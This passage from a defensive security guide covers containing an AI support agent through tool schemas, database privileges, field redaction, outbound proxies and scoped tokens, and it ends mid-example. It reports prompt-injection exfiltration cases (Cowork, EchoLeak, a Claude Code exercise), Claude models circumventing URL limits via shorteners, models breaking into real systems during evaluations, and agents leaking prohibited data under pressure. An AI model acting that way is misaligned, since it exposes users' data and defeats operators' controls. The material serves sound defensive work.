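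Adobe's *Mass assignment* describes a page that lets users edit their first and last names. The code loads the logged-in user's record, copies every field from the request into it and saves the result. If the request also contains an `id`, that value replaces the user's own, and the code overwrites somebody else's record. If it contains `is_admin`, the user can become an administrator. Tests that send only the two names don't reveal the flaw.

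For reads, *API 03:2023* describes services that return whole database records and rely on the app to hide what users shouldn't see. An attacker who calls the service directly gets the full records. Telling an agent in its prompt to ignore a card number relies on the same design, with the model in place of the app.

Letting the agent choose its fields is only slightly better. In an example from *PrivacyPeek* (2026), an agent needs two blood test results from a patient's record. It can request just those two fields, but if it requests `*`, meaning all fields, it also gets the patient's national identity number and home address. Both requests are valid, so the patient's privacy depends on which one the agent writes.

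### Limits on requests

A schema can list every argument that a call may contain and reject the rest. For the refund on ticket 4182, the gateway could build this one from the shop's records:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id":   {"const": "9127"},
    "amount_gbp": {"type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "maximum": 60},
    "reason":     {"enum": ["lost", "damaged", "late"]}
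  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount_gbp", "reason"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The order number has one permitted value, the amount has a range, and the reason must come from a short list. The last line is easy to forget, but without it the agent could add a `refund_account` containing a bank account number from the complaint, because JSON Schema by default accepts properties that the schema doesn't mention. A payment system written like Adobe's example would store it. The security vendor Invicti recommends rejecting requests with unexpected properties instead of ignoring the properties. Rejection also leaves the shop with evidence that something tried to change the account.

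The schema has no field for the refund account because the payment record already identifies the card. The shop's own code could supply the order number too.

The range of values allowed in a field needs as much thought as the choice of which fields to allow. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives the example of a tool that sets how many copies of an application should run. An agent may have good reasons to change that number, but setting it to zero shuts the application down, so the gateway has to set a minimum above zero.

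*ToolFence* (2026) proposes sorting tool-call arguments into three groups by how their values may be set. Some values are fixed before the agent starts, some must come from a named field in the result of an earlier tool call, and the agent may choose the rest freely because they don't affect authority. A separate model assigns arguments to these groups using only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so text that the agent reads later can't influence the assignment. Ordinary code then overwrites parts of that model's output, including the stated effect of each tool, with values from a reviewed list.

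A value from an earlier result is only as trustworthy as the field it came from. If the shop took the refund account from a box on the complaint form, the check would approve a refund to whichever account the customer typed there.

### Limits on responses

A gateway or database can reduce what comes back in several ways:

| Control | Effect on ticket 4182 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Row filtering | A search for the customer's orders returns only order 9127 | The agent may take one order for the whole history |
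| Field removal | The card number is absent from the order | Other fields may reveal the same information |
| Masking | The agent receives "card ending 4417" | The visible part narrows down the rest |
| Pattern redaction | Software replaces a card number that the customer typed in the complaint | Software misses unusual formats, such as digits spelled out as words |

Millstone and colleagues filter rows before they remove fields, because the filter may depend on a field that the agent isn't allowed to receive. They guarantee that removed fields will be absent, but describe pattern redaction as best effort, since nobody can list every way to write a secret in free text.

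A list of fields to keep is safer than a list of fields to remove because it excludes new fields automatically. If the payments team adds a column for the customer's date of birth, a list of fields to remove will let that column through until somebody notices.

To apply either list, the gateway needs a description of the fields in a response. MCP tools had no way to declare these fields until mid-2025, and most still don't. In a 2026 count cited by Millstone and colleagues, only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers declared an output schema. For the other tools, someone has to change the server or write a schema for it, and then keep that schema up to date.

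#### Column privileges and row policies in PostgreSQL

If the shop's data is in a PostgreSQL database, the database can apply some of these limits itself. The role in the previous section, `support_reader`, had permission to read the whole `orders` table. Revoking its access to the card number wouldn't help, because, according to PostgreSQL's *GRANT*, a permission on the whole table is unaffected by changes to one column. The shop has to remove the broad permission first and then name the permitted columns:

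```sql
REVOKE SELECT ON orders FROM support_reader;
GRANT SELECT (id, ticket_id, item, status, value_gbp)
  ON orders TO support_reader;

ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY one_ticket ON orders FOR SELECT TO support_reader
  USING (ticket_id = 4182);
```

The last two statements restrict the rows. The policy contains a fixed ticket number, so the shop would need a separate role for each ticket, but an agent that writes its own SQL can't change the number.

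According to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, superusers bypass row security, and the table's owner normally does too, so the agent needs to connect as a different role. Multiple policies combine with OR by default, so adding a second one may widen access. Policies marked as restrictive combine with AND instead. If an administrator enables row security but writes no policy, the default is safe because ordinary roles get no rows.

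### Refusing a call or narrowing it

PostgreSQL rejects a query that uses a column the user has no privilege to access, whereas a row policy limits the query to the rows the user is allowed to access. In PostgreSQL's example, a user called Alice may read every column in a table of user accounts except the password hashes. When she asks for the whole table, she gets an error, and she has to name the permitted columns to get any data. But when she tries to change another user's name, the database reports that it updated zero rows and doesn't mention the policy.

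Silent narrowing is convenient when the caller doesn't need what was removed. If the agent asks for order 9127 and receives it without the card number, it can still resolve the ticket, whereas refusing the request would stop the agent for no benefit.

Filtering rows becomes dangerous when the agent draws a conclusion from what is missing. Suppose the agent searches for other lost parcels reported by the same customer, and the row filter hides nine earlier reports. The agent could easily conclude that this is the customer's first claim. If the search had been refused, the agent would at least have known that it didn't have the answer. PostgreSQL's documentation warns of a similar problem with backups, where a row policy could silently omit some of the data. To prevent this, PostgreSQL has a setting that raises an error whenever a policy would have filtered the results. An agent that counts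 records or checks for duplicates needs the same protection.

Millstone and colleagues acknowledge that filtering can mislead an agent, and that a warning may reveal that protected data exists. The shop could avoid revealing this by attaching the same notice, such as "Results cover ticket 4182 only", to every search result. Because the notice never changes, the agent can't use it to tell whether the filter removed anything.

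Their production system also adapts each tool's description to the agent's permissions. It omits removed fields from both the description and the response, and includes limits on arguments in the schema. The agent then doesn't expect a card number, for example, and is less likely to report its absence as a fault.

Changes to data call for more caution. If the agent requests a £600 refund and the gateway quietly reduces it to £60, the agent may tell the customer that £600 is on its way. The gateway should instead refuse the call and state the limit, which doesn't need to be secret. Removing a field can look harmless but still alter what a request does. If the gateway removes `priority` from a ticket update, some services will keep the stored priority and others will erase it. Millstone and colleagues allow a gateway to drop a field only where the service is known to keep the old value. They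 also require somebody to declare which direction is restrictive before the gateway may adjust a number. For example, reducing a refund is safer, but reducing the number of running copies of a program may cause an outage.

Narrowing a search has its own trap. Suppose the agent asks for orders that are lost or late, and the gateway adds the ticket number to the end of the query:

```sql
WHERE status = 'lost' OR status = 'late' AND ticket_id = 4182
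```

SQL evaluates AND before OR, so this returns every lost order in the shop. The gateway needs to put parentheses around the agent's part. If it can't ensure that both conditions will apply, it should refuse the search.

### An experiment with field controls

Millstone and colleagues tested these controls in August 2026 on mock versions of Jira, a work-tracking system, and ServiceNow, an IT support system. The researchers work at Redpanda, which runs a production version of the gateway, so they had an interest in a good result. The experiment used a simplified version of the gateway, which they released with the transcripts and scoring code.

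The study ran 71 custom tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Not every model was tested with every protection, which left 17 combinations of model and protection. Each task ran three times in each combination, for a total of 3,621 trials (71 × 17 × 3). The main comparison was between agents whose prompt contained six rules about handling data and agents that had the same prompt plus the gateway.

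A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the model, if an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or if a forbidden change took effect. Software identified failures from the recorded calls. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether the agent had done the task.

| Outcome, across all four models | No rules | Prompt rules | Prompt rules and gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any recorded failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
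| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Permitted work done without a disclosure or other failure | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The prompt rules made the agents disclose much less protected data in their answers but hardly changed what they read. This is expected, because the protected data was usually inside a record that the agent had a reason to open, so the model received the data before it could apply a rule about it.

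The tasks came from 35 scenarios, most with one task and the largest with 12. When each scenario counted equally, the gateway reduced the failure rate by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). This is less than the 57.4-point reduction in the raw figures, but still large. The prompt alone did not outperform the gateway in any scenario.

The near-zero failure rate is not very surprising. The researchers wrote both the policies and the definition of protected data, so a correctly built gateway should remove almost everything the software counts as a failure. The more useful findings are how little effect the prompt had and how much work the agents could still complete.

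They also had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, review what the agent wrote before anyone received it. With Sonnet as the agent, 58.6% of trials still failed, because the reviewer acted only after the data had reached the agent and any changes had taken effect.

#### What each control added

A further test with Sonnet added the controls in stages:

| Controls in use | Trials with no recorded failure | Tasks fulfilled |
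|---|---|---|
| Record controls (refusing calls, narrowing searches, filtering rows) | 46.7% | 75.1% |
| Plus field removal | 69.4% | 70.0% |
| Plus field masking and limits on writable fields | 88.6% | 65.7% |
| Plus pattern redaction | 100.0% | 66.2% |

Record controls alone left more than half the trials unprotected, because an agent that could read a record received everything in it. Field removal deleted protected notes, masking hid email addresses in a staff directory, and pattern redaction removed passwords and keys that people had left in ordinary text. The 100% result depends on the secrets in these tasks having recognizable formats.

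#### Why fulfilment fell

In the main comparison, the share of fulfilled tasks fell from 79.1% to 60.9%. The researchers chose tasks in which a policy ought to intervene, so this fall doesn't measure how often the gateway would wrongly refuse ordinary work. The gateway was supposed to refuse ten of the 71 tasks, hold two for approval, narrow 54 and pass only five unchanged. The judge still counted the refused and held tasks as work to complete, so all 12 scored zero. They make up 17% of the tasks and could account for most of the 18-point fall.

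Agents fulfilled 71.7% of the tasks that the gateway narrowed and 90.0% of those it did not, but five tasks are far too few to estimate a rate of false refusals. A company would need to replay its own ordinary traffic to estimate that rate.

#### Faults in the experiment

A defect in the mock systems' search code made them mishandle searches to which the gateway had added a condition. This happened in 116 trials of the main comparison. In 65 of these, the search became broader than it should have been, and in the others the results lost their order. Leaving out all 116 trials changes the reduction in failures from 41.2 to 40.5 points. Another 39 of the 3,621 trials never finished. If all the missing results in the main comparison had been unfavorable to the gateway, the reduction would still have been 33.8 points.

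An attacker model, Claude Opus 4.7, also pressured the agents for up to 15 turns on 20 of the tasks. It caused failures in 173 of 231 completed runs without the gateway and 2 of 227 with it. But it had no information about how the gateway worked and didn't probe it for faults, so a determined attacker might succeed more often.

### What a removed field can still reveal

The gateway failed in only a few trials. In four of the 1,065 trials with all the controls on, the agent's answer contained a protected email address that the agent had never received. It had worked out the address from the person's name and the company's usual format, sometimes while explaining why it wouldn't disclose it. In a fifth trial, the gateway hid the email field but let the agent search on it. The agent searched for addresses containing "@partner" and got two matches, then searched for "yara" and "singh" and got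 one match each. The software recorded no failure because no address appeared anywhere.

Millstone and colleagues recognize the second case as a version of the tracker problem, which database researchers described in 1979. Several permitted counts can together reveal a fact that no single count does. This can take few queries. If the shop hid card numbers but let the agent search for payments with a card number below some value, each search on payment 9127 would halve the remaining possibilities. A 16-digit number has at most 10¹⁶ possible values, which is less than 2⁵⁴, so 54 searches would be enough to find it.

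Removing a field guarantees only that its value is absent from the response. To show that nothing about the value leaks, one would have to prove something stronger. Let d be the data that the agent may receive, h the hidden data, and R(d, h) everything that the agent observes, including counts, error messages and the order of results. The hidden data has no influence if

R(d, h) = R(d, h′) for every possible h and h′.

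Security researchers call this property noninterference. The searches for "yara" and "singh" violate it, because a different hidden address would have produced different counts. The reconstructed addresses don't necessarily violate it, because the agent would have made the same guess whatever the hidden field contained. The guess was right because companies build addresses from names. Even a system proven to satisfy noninterference could therefore leak addresses this way. The data's owner would have to hide the names as well or accept that the addresses are guessable.

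Partial masking has a similar limit. Some businesses show the first six and last four digits of a 16-digit card number. That leaves six hidden digits, or a million combinations, but the last digit is a checksum of the others, so only 100,000 of them are valid. Showing only the last four digits is much safer.

To block the counting attack more directly, the gateway should refuse the agent's searches on hidden fields while still letting its own rules search on them. PostgreSQL's column privileges work this way: a role that can't read a column can't use it in a search condition. Row policies also help because the database applies them before the caller's conditions, so the agent can count only the rows it is allowed to read.

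An agent may still be able to infer some data it cannot read. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, checks on unique values bypass row policies. If the agent could create customer accounts and each needed a unique email address, it could learn from an error that somebody was already a customer. Millstone and colleagues suggest rounding counts, refusing to report on very small groups and limiting the number of related searches. They tested none of these measures, and limiting searches requires a record of earlier calls.

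### Copying permitted data into arguments

Removing fields doesn't help when the agent needs the data for one purpose and then sends it elsewhere for another. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this unauthorized context disclosure in *The Claws in Plain Sight*. To test it, in August 2026 they gave agents an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked them to prepare neutral background for a product offer. The tool had fields for all four attributes, although the policy prohibited sending them. In most sessions, a memo also claimed the attributes were necessary. The mildest memo asked for the customer's age, and the strongest cited an override by a compliance manager.

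The researchers tested every combination of six levels of pressure and four versions of the privacy instructions once with each of five models, for a total of 120 sessions. Half of the sessions produced a call containing at least one prohibited value. Those 60 calls contained an average of 3.25 of the four prohibited values (195 in total), so an agent that disclosed anything usually disclosed most of the profile.

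| Privacy instructions in the prompt | Sessions with a disclosure |
|---|---|
| None | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| Share as little data as possible | 18 of 30 (60.0%) |
| Do not send these four attributes | 14 of 30 (46.7%) |
| The same ban, with priority over memos and claims of authority | 8 of 30 (26.7%) |

With the strongest instructions, neither DeepSeek model disclosed data in any session, but the three Claude models together still did in 8 of 18 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest overall disclosure rate, at 75.0%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 the lowest, at 20.8%. Haiku's rate is low partly because ten of its 24 responses contained no readable call, and the researchers counted these as sessions without a disclosure. Five of the 14 readable responses, or 36%, disclosed data.

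These percentages come from one artificial task with one session per combination, so they can't be used to predict how often real agents would do this. The researchers also recorded the proposed calls without executing them. The experiment does show that a valid call to a permitted tool can contain data that doesn't belong there. Reading the agent's explanations wouldn't reliably reveal this. The DeepSeek models disclosed data in 26 sessions without mentioning an exception to the policy.

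Dong and colleagues also looked for subtler leaks, in which a hidden income changes the agent's choice of product without appearing in the call. They varied the income across 60 calls to the DeepSeek models, and the product tier stayed the same in all of them. When the policy let the models choose a tier by income, they chose correctly in all 30 calls, so the test could have detected an effect. The result is mildly reassuring, but it covers only two models and one kind of decision.

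The proposed defence checks each value in a call against a record of where it came from, what it may be used for, and which field and destination may receive it. In a small test with prepared calls, it blocked all 21 prohibited calls and allowed all three permitted ones. This result shows that the code works as intended, but it is weak evidence of how the defence would perform on calls that agents write themselves. The defence detects exact copies of a value and conversions that somebody has registered in advance, so it wouldn't detect the occupation "nurse" in the phrase "works shifts on a hospital ward".

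The shop can avoid much of this problem by giving the agent fewer places to put data. The refund request has no field for personal details, and its reason must be one of three words. If the reason were free text, the agent could copy the customer's whole complaint into it, or ask the payments team to use a different bank account. The reply to the customer has to be free text, so anything the agent has read could end up there. `get_order` should therefore never return a card number, because the shop can't make the agent forget it.

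## Limiting where requests and data can go

The shop can't fully control what the agent writes in its reply on ticket 4182, but it can control who receives the reply. To do this, it must check three kinds of destination for each request: the network host, the account on that host, and the recipient or payee in the request's arguments.

| Destination | For the reply | For the refund | Where the shop can check it |
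|---|---|---|---|
| Host | `api.mail.example`, the email provider | `api.pay.example`, the payment provider | An outbound proxy or firewall |
| Account | The shop's account with the email provider | The shop's merchant account | The component that attaches the credential |
| Recipient or payee | The customer's address on the ticket | The card that paid | The gateway or the tool, using the shop's records |

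### An approved email service and a stranger's address

Suppose the shop checks the host and the account but not the recipient, and an instruction hidden in the complaint gets the agent to send this:

```
POST https://api.mail.example/v1/messages
Authorization: Bearer <the shop's key>

{"to": "stranger@example.net",
 "subject": "Order 9127",
 "text": "..."}
```

The email provider's host is on the shop's list of approved hosts and the key belongs to the shop, so the provider delivers the order details to a stranger. Email providers deliver to any address, so approving the host effectively approves every recipient.

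The gateway could compare `to` with the address on the ticket, but it's simpler to give the agent a `reply_to_customer` tool whose only argument is the text, and have the shop's code look up the address. Any `cc` or `bcc` fields need the same treatment. Replying only to the address on the ticket will annoy the occasional customer who writes from work and wants the answer sent to a personal address, and a member of staff will have to handle those requests.

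Whether a recipient is allowed can also depend on the data being sent. In an example from Dong and colleagues, an agent may use a person's occupation to route a support request but may not send that occupation to a marketing service. The shop might similarly let an agent give a courier the customer's address but not their order history.

### How an outbound proxy enforces an allowlist

Host limits matter most for agents that can run code, because these can make web requests without using a tool. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the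 user, so there was nothing unusual for a detector to flag. Anthropic concludes that the only reliable protection would have been in the environment, by keeping the credentials file out of Claude's reach and blocking the outgoing request.

An outbound proxy is a server that makes connections to other networks on the agent's behalf. It handles a request to `https://api.mail.example/v1/messages` as follows:

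1. A firewall drops every outgoing connection from the agent's machine except those to the proxy. Without the firewall, a program could ignore the proxy and connect directly.
2. The proxy compares the host name with the allowlist. It has to match the whole name, because a rule that accepts anything beginning with `api.mail.example` also accepts `api.mail.example.attacker.test`.
3. The proxy resolves the name, which means looking up its numerical addresses in the Domain Name System (DNS).
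4. It checks those addresses against a list of ranges that the agent must never reach.
5. It connects to an address it has just checked, without looking the name up again. Whoever controls a domain can return a harmless address for the check and an internal one a moment later, a trick called DNS rebinding.
6. If the response redirects the agent's software to another address, the new request goes through all the same checks.

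Most of the ranges to block appear in Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, which recommends blocking them when MCP clients fetch login information:

| Range | What is there |
|---|---|
| `10.0.0.0/8`, `172.16.0.0/12`, `192.168.0.0/16` | Private networks, such as the shop's own databases |
| `127.0.0.0/8`, `::1` | Loopback addresses, by which a machine connects to itself |
| `169.254.0.0/16` | Link-local addresses, including the cloud metadata service |
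| `fc00::/7`, `fe80::/10` | Private and link-local addresses in IPv6, the newer address format |

The number after the slash is how many leading bits are fixed, so `10.0.0.0/8` covers every address that starts with 10. A machine rented from a large cloud provider can look up information about itself through the metadata service at `169.254.169.254`. That information often includes credentials for the provider's other services, so an agent that can reach this address may be able to get those credentials and use the machine's access.

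Model Context Protocol guidance advises against writing the address check by hand, because homemade code often misses addresses written in octal, in hexadecimal or inside an IPv6 address. Ready-made proxies such as Stripe's Smokescreen handle these forms. Tuskira's gateway, which attaches credentials to agents' calls, blocks private and loopback addresses by default and always blocks the metadata address. But Pogorelec notes that the gateway's demonstration setup allows loopback connections for local testing, and that Tuskira tells users to remove this exception on any shared system.

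Redirects can defeat checks that look only at the original address. Anthropic limits the length of the addresses that some of its fetch tools accept, partly to block injection attacks. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, several Claude models got around the limit with free URL shorteners, which turn a long address into a short one that redirects to it. A tool that follows redirects itself should therefore check each new address or stop at the first redirect.

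Encryption limits what a proxy can check. For an HTTPS request, the agent's software gives the proxy the name of a host to connect to, then encrypts everything it sends over that connection. The proxy can check the host name but not the path, the account or the recipient. Where many sites share the same servers, the encrypted request may even be for a different site from the one the proxy approved.

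The proxy has to decrypt traffic to check more than the host name. An administrator installs a certificate on the agent's machine so that its programs accept the proxy in place of the real host. The proxy then decrypts each request, checks it and encrypts it again before forwarding it. This makes passwords and customer data readable in the proxy's memory, and it breaks programs that accept only the real host's certificate. A reasonable compromise is to decrypt only the traffic to hosts where the proxy needs to check the account or the operation.

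### Server-side request forgery

An agent that is blocked from reaching an address may be able to get a service that can reach it to make the request instead. This is server-side request forgery, a form of the confused deputy problem. The borrowed authority is often just the service's position inside the network, because many internal services accept any request from a neighbouring machine.

Suppose the shop has a tool called `fetch_tracking_page`, which takes a web address and returns the page. A customer's complaint contains a "tracking link" that points to an internal administration page. The agent passes the link to the tool, and the tool server, which is inside the shop's network, fetches the page. The agent's own proxy can't block the request, because the request comes from the tool server and not from the agent's machine.

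The best remedy is to have the tool take a tracking number and a courier's name from a short list instead of an address. The shop's code can then build the address, so the customer can't choose the host. A tool that must accept any address should run behind its own outbound proxy, with the same checks on addresses and redirects.

MCP clients are also vulnerable. When a client connects to a server that requires a login, it fetches login information from addresses the server supplies. Model Context Protocol warns that a malicious server could supply internal addresses, and that the client's later error messages might send the contents back to the server. Some authorization servers have the same weakness because they fetch a description of each new client from an address the client supplies. An organization therefore remains exposed if it puts a proxy around its agents but not around its login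 system.

### Allowed hosts where outsiders have accounts

A host check works well if only the organization can receive data at that host, which is true of few popular services. The software developer Simon Willison examined the environment where Claude runs code and found a proxy with a strict allowlist. The list included GitHub and the main package registries for JavaScript and Python, which are sensible choices for a coding tool. But anyone can open a GitHub account, and the host name is the same whether the agent uploads a file to its user's account or to an attacker's.

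Anthropic had this problem with Claude Cowork, which works on files in a folder the user selects and runs code in a virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software. The virtual machine could connect only to approved hosts, which had to include Anthropic's API because the product depends on it. In an attack disclosed to the company, a file in the folder contained hidden instructions and an API key from the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's API was an approved host.

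Willison (2026), writing on 14 January, credits the security company PromptArmor with the discovery. The researcher Rehberger had reported a similar upload route in another Claude product the previous October. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Turn Claude AI Into Data Thief With New Attack*, Anthropic at first dismissed his report as a model safety issue, outside the scope of its vulnerability programme, but accepted it as a valid security issue on 30 October. Treating the problem as a model safety issue suggests better training as the remedy, but here the network also allowed uploads to anyone's account.

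Anthropic fixed Cowork by checking which account each request uses. A proxy inside the virtual machine intercepts traffic to the API and passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects an attacker's key. The proxy runs there because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests apart from other customers'. The company now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", since approving a host also approves every function reachable through it.

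The shop can also have its gateway remove any credential the agent supplies and attach the shop's own. Restricting the audience of the shop's token wouldn't achieve this, because it limits where that token works but doesn't stop the agent from sending data with an attacker's key, which is valid at the attacker's own provider.

Controlling the credential doesn't always determine which account receives the data. Cloud storage services often identify the customer's storage area in the host name or path, and some areas accept uploads without a credential. A wildcard allowlist entry such as `*.storage.example` therefore allows requests to every customer's storage, including an attacker's. The entry should name the shop's own area and the permitted methods. An agent using the right account can still send data out, for example by posting a public comment or sharing a document with an outsider. Those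 operations need a recipient check like the one for email.

#### EchoLeak

Some hosts are dangerous because they pass requests on. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read its user's email and files. Researchers at Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Copilot couldn't send email, but its answers could contain images, which the user's app loaded automatically. An email from an outsider could get Copilot to put private data in an image's address, so that loading the image sent the data out without the user clicking on anything.

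The app loaded images only from approved hosts, which should have prevented this. But one of those hosts was a Microsoft service that fetched other addresses on request, and it relayed the data to the attacker's server. An allowlist can't limit where data goes if an approved host will fetch any address. This is presumably why Cowork's new proxy also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something.

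Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to do anything. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* lists the flaw's severity score as 9.3, in the critical range, and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it.

EchoLeak also shows that data can leave by routes other than an agent's tools. If the shop's staff review draft replies in a web dashboard, the dashboard will display text that the agent wrote after reading a stranger's complaint, so it should not load any remote images in that text.

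### When the prompt is wrong about the network

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were told in their prompts that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. The machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that ran the environment. Anthropic found the break-ins by reviewing 141,006 test runs.

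In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It had first emphasized that the models believed the targets were simulated, but now concluded that they had discounted evidence that the targets were real and acted recklessly. The difference doesn't matter much for network design, because a sentence in a prompt has no effect on which connections a machine can make, whether or not the model believes it. Anthropic thinks that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

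The people running the tests were also mistaken, so an operator's belief about a network is not enough either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls for outside testers to run cybersecurity evaluations without internet access by default, allow a connection only to the model's API, and verify this configuration before every evaluation. It also recommends writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the first remains a valid instruction if the network turns out to be open. The network itself still has to block access.

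The shop can run the same kind of check before the agent starts. A script on the agent's machine tries to reach an unlisted host, both through the proxy and directly, and then tries the metadata address. If any attempt succeeds, the agent doesn't start. The script takes a few seconds and would also catch a firewall rule that someone had removed and forgotten to restore.

In October, Anthropic extended its suspension of live internet access from cybersecurity and some other high-risk evaluations to all internal evaluations, after finding that models had taken unintended actions on real websites, such as submitting forms. The suspension will last until the company confirms that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic has moved some public evaluations offline and dropped others, so isolation has reduced the evaluations it can run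 even though it can build its own test environments.

### Agents that need the open web

An allowlist hardly hinders the agent's work on ticket 4182, which requires only the shop's own systems. It can also make an agent more convenient to use. Claude Code asked users for permission 84% less often after Anthropic put it in a sandbox that limited where it could write files and denied network access by default.

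Allowlists work less well for open-ended research. An agent investigating why parcels keep disappearing in Leeds might need a courier's service notices, local news, a residents' forum and a page that nobody at the shop has heard of. A short allowlist will block most of these, while a long one lets the agent reach hosts that nobody has examined. The shop would do better to restrict the agent to reading, fetch the material beforehand, or separate the agent that browses from the agent that has the private data.

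#### Read-only fetching

A tool that can only read web pages prevents uploads, but an agent that can write its own addresses can still put a customer's details in one and send them to whoever runs the site. Anthropic's fetch tool therefore refuses addresses that the model makes up. It accepts those that the user entered or a search returned, and the operator can also restrict it to an allowlist of domains. Willison (2025) considers the ban on made-up addresses the most protective part of the design.

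He also points out that many applications paste outside text into the user's message, and the tool treats any address in that message as approved. If the shop passes the customer's complaint to the model as a user message, the tool can fetch every link in the complaint.

The tool also used to accept links from pages it had already fetched. Willison (2026) describes how the researcher Ayush Paul used this to extract a user's name, home city and employer from Claude. Paul's site offered Claude a series of links, and Claude's choices among them spelled out the data. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages.

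This kind of leak is slow but hard to eliminate. If each fetch is a choice among k links that an attacker can observe, then n fetches can convey any one of

kⁿ

different messages, even ignoring the timing of the requests. With 26 links on each page, 12 fetches give 26¹² ≈ 9.5 × 10¹⁶ possible messages, which is enough to convey any 16-digit card number. An agent that can write any address needs only one fetch. Restricting the choice of links therefore reduces how fast data can leave, and if an attacker controls even one of the available pages, whether the agent opens it can still reveal a yes or a no.

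Some fetch tools bypass the proxy, just as tools on a model provider's servers bypass a gateway. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* warns that Cowork's network controls don't cover its web search and web fetch, and recommends turning web search off unless people need it.

#### Prefetched content

The shop can instead collect the pages before the agent starts and then run the agent without web access. The pages may still contain injected instructions, but the agent can't send a request to the people who wrote them. For ticket 4182, the shop's code could fetch the courier's tracking record when the customer files the complaint and attach it to the ticket, so the agent has what it needs without handling a link.

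Prefetching, like narrow tools, requires somebody to predict what the agent will need. The agent investigating Leeds might read that a depot had moved in March and have no way to look up where it went. It could end by listing more pages for the shop to fetch, but because the agent wrote the addresses, a person or a strict filter has to check them before anything fetches them. Prefetching suits questions whose sources hardly change from one case to the next.

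#### Separate agents for browsing and private data

For real research, the shop can use two agents, one that browses the web but has no customer data and another that reads the shop's records but has no web access. This keeps private data away from untrusted pages and the means of sending it out, but only if the shop also controls what passes between the agents.

The browsing agent's findings may contain an attacker's instructions. Anthropic suggests having such an agent return structured facts instead of raw text, but warns that the main agent may trust the findings more than an ordinary web page because they came from another agent it works with. The shop could limit the findings to a depot name from its own list, a date and one of a few kinds of disruption. An attacker could still supply a false date, but could not write an instruction in these fields.

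The questions that the agent with the records sends to the browsing agent can leak data. "Were there disruptions at the Leeds depot in May?" is harmless, but the agent could also ask whether a named customer has complained about other shops, and the browsing agent would then type that name into a search engine. If the shop builds each question from a depot and a month, the agent with the records can't add a name or ask about anything else, so an investigator with an unusual question will have to write it themselves.

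## Limiting a credential's audience, scope and lifetime

Anyone who copies the agent's access token can use it from another machine, where the shop's gateway and outbound proxy can't check the requests. The payment system can then check only the token and the request. The shop can prepare by limiting which service accepts the token, what it permits there and how long it works.

### The contents of one access token

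Suppose a clerk assigns ticket 4182 to the agent, and the gateway approves the £60 refund. The gateway then presents an access token to the payment system. Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which contain readable data and a signature. Decoded and without its signature, this one might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "sub": "clerk-27",
  "act": {"sub": "support-agent:ticket-4182"},
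  "aud": "https://payments.shop.example",
  "scope": "refund:9127",
  "iat": 1796378400,
  "exp": 1796378700
}
```

The issuer, `iss`, is the authorization server that created the token. The subject, `sub`, is the clerk whose authority the token represents, and `act` identifies the agent acting on this ticket. The audience, `aud`, is the only service that should accept the token. The scope covers refunds on order 9127. The last two fields give the times of issue and expiry in seconds since the start of 1970, here 10:00 and 10:05 UTC on 4 December 2026.

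The payment system checks the token before it acts on the request:

| Check | Attack it stops |
|---|---|
| The signature matches the key of an issuer that the payment system already trusts | Someone forges a token, or changes `refund:9127` to `refund:5530` in a real one |
| The audience is the payment system | Someone steals a token for the ticket system and presents it here |
| The token has not expired | Someone finds yesterday's token in a log |
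| The scope covers this operation on this order | The agent uses a valid token to refund another order |
| This agent may act for this clerk | An agent on some other task borrows the clerk's authority |
| The payment system's own rules allow the refund | The agent requests £600 with a valid token |

The payment system has to get the issuer's key and the list of acceptable signature algorithms from its own configuration. If it took them from the token, a forger could supply both.

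The check in the last row is easy to leave out because a token that passes every other check seems to authorize the request. Model Context Protocol guidance lists relying on a token's scopes without any authorization logic in the server as a common mistake.

The signature prevents changes but doesn't hide the token's contents, so anyone who obtains the token can read it. That is a good reason to identify the clerk by a number instead of an email address.

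### Asking for a token that works at one service

A program can tell the issuer where it plans to use a token by adding a `resource` parameter to its request. Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig define this parameter in *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*, also known as RFC 8707. The agent software could use it to request a token for the gateway (shown here without the encoding that web forms need):

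```
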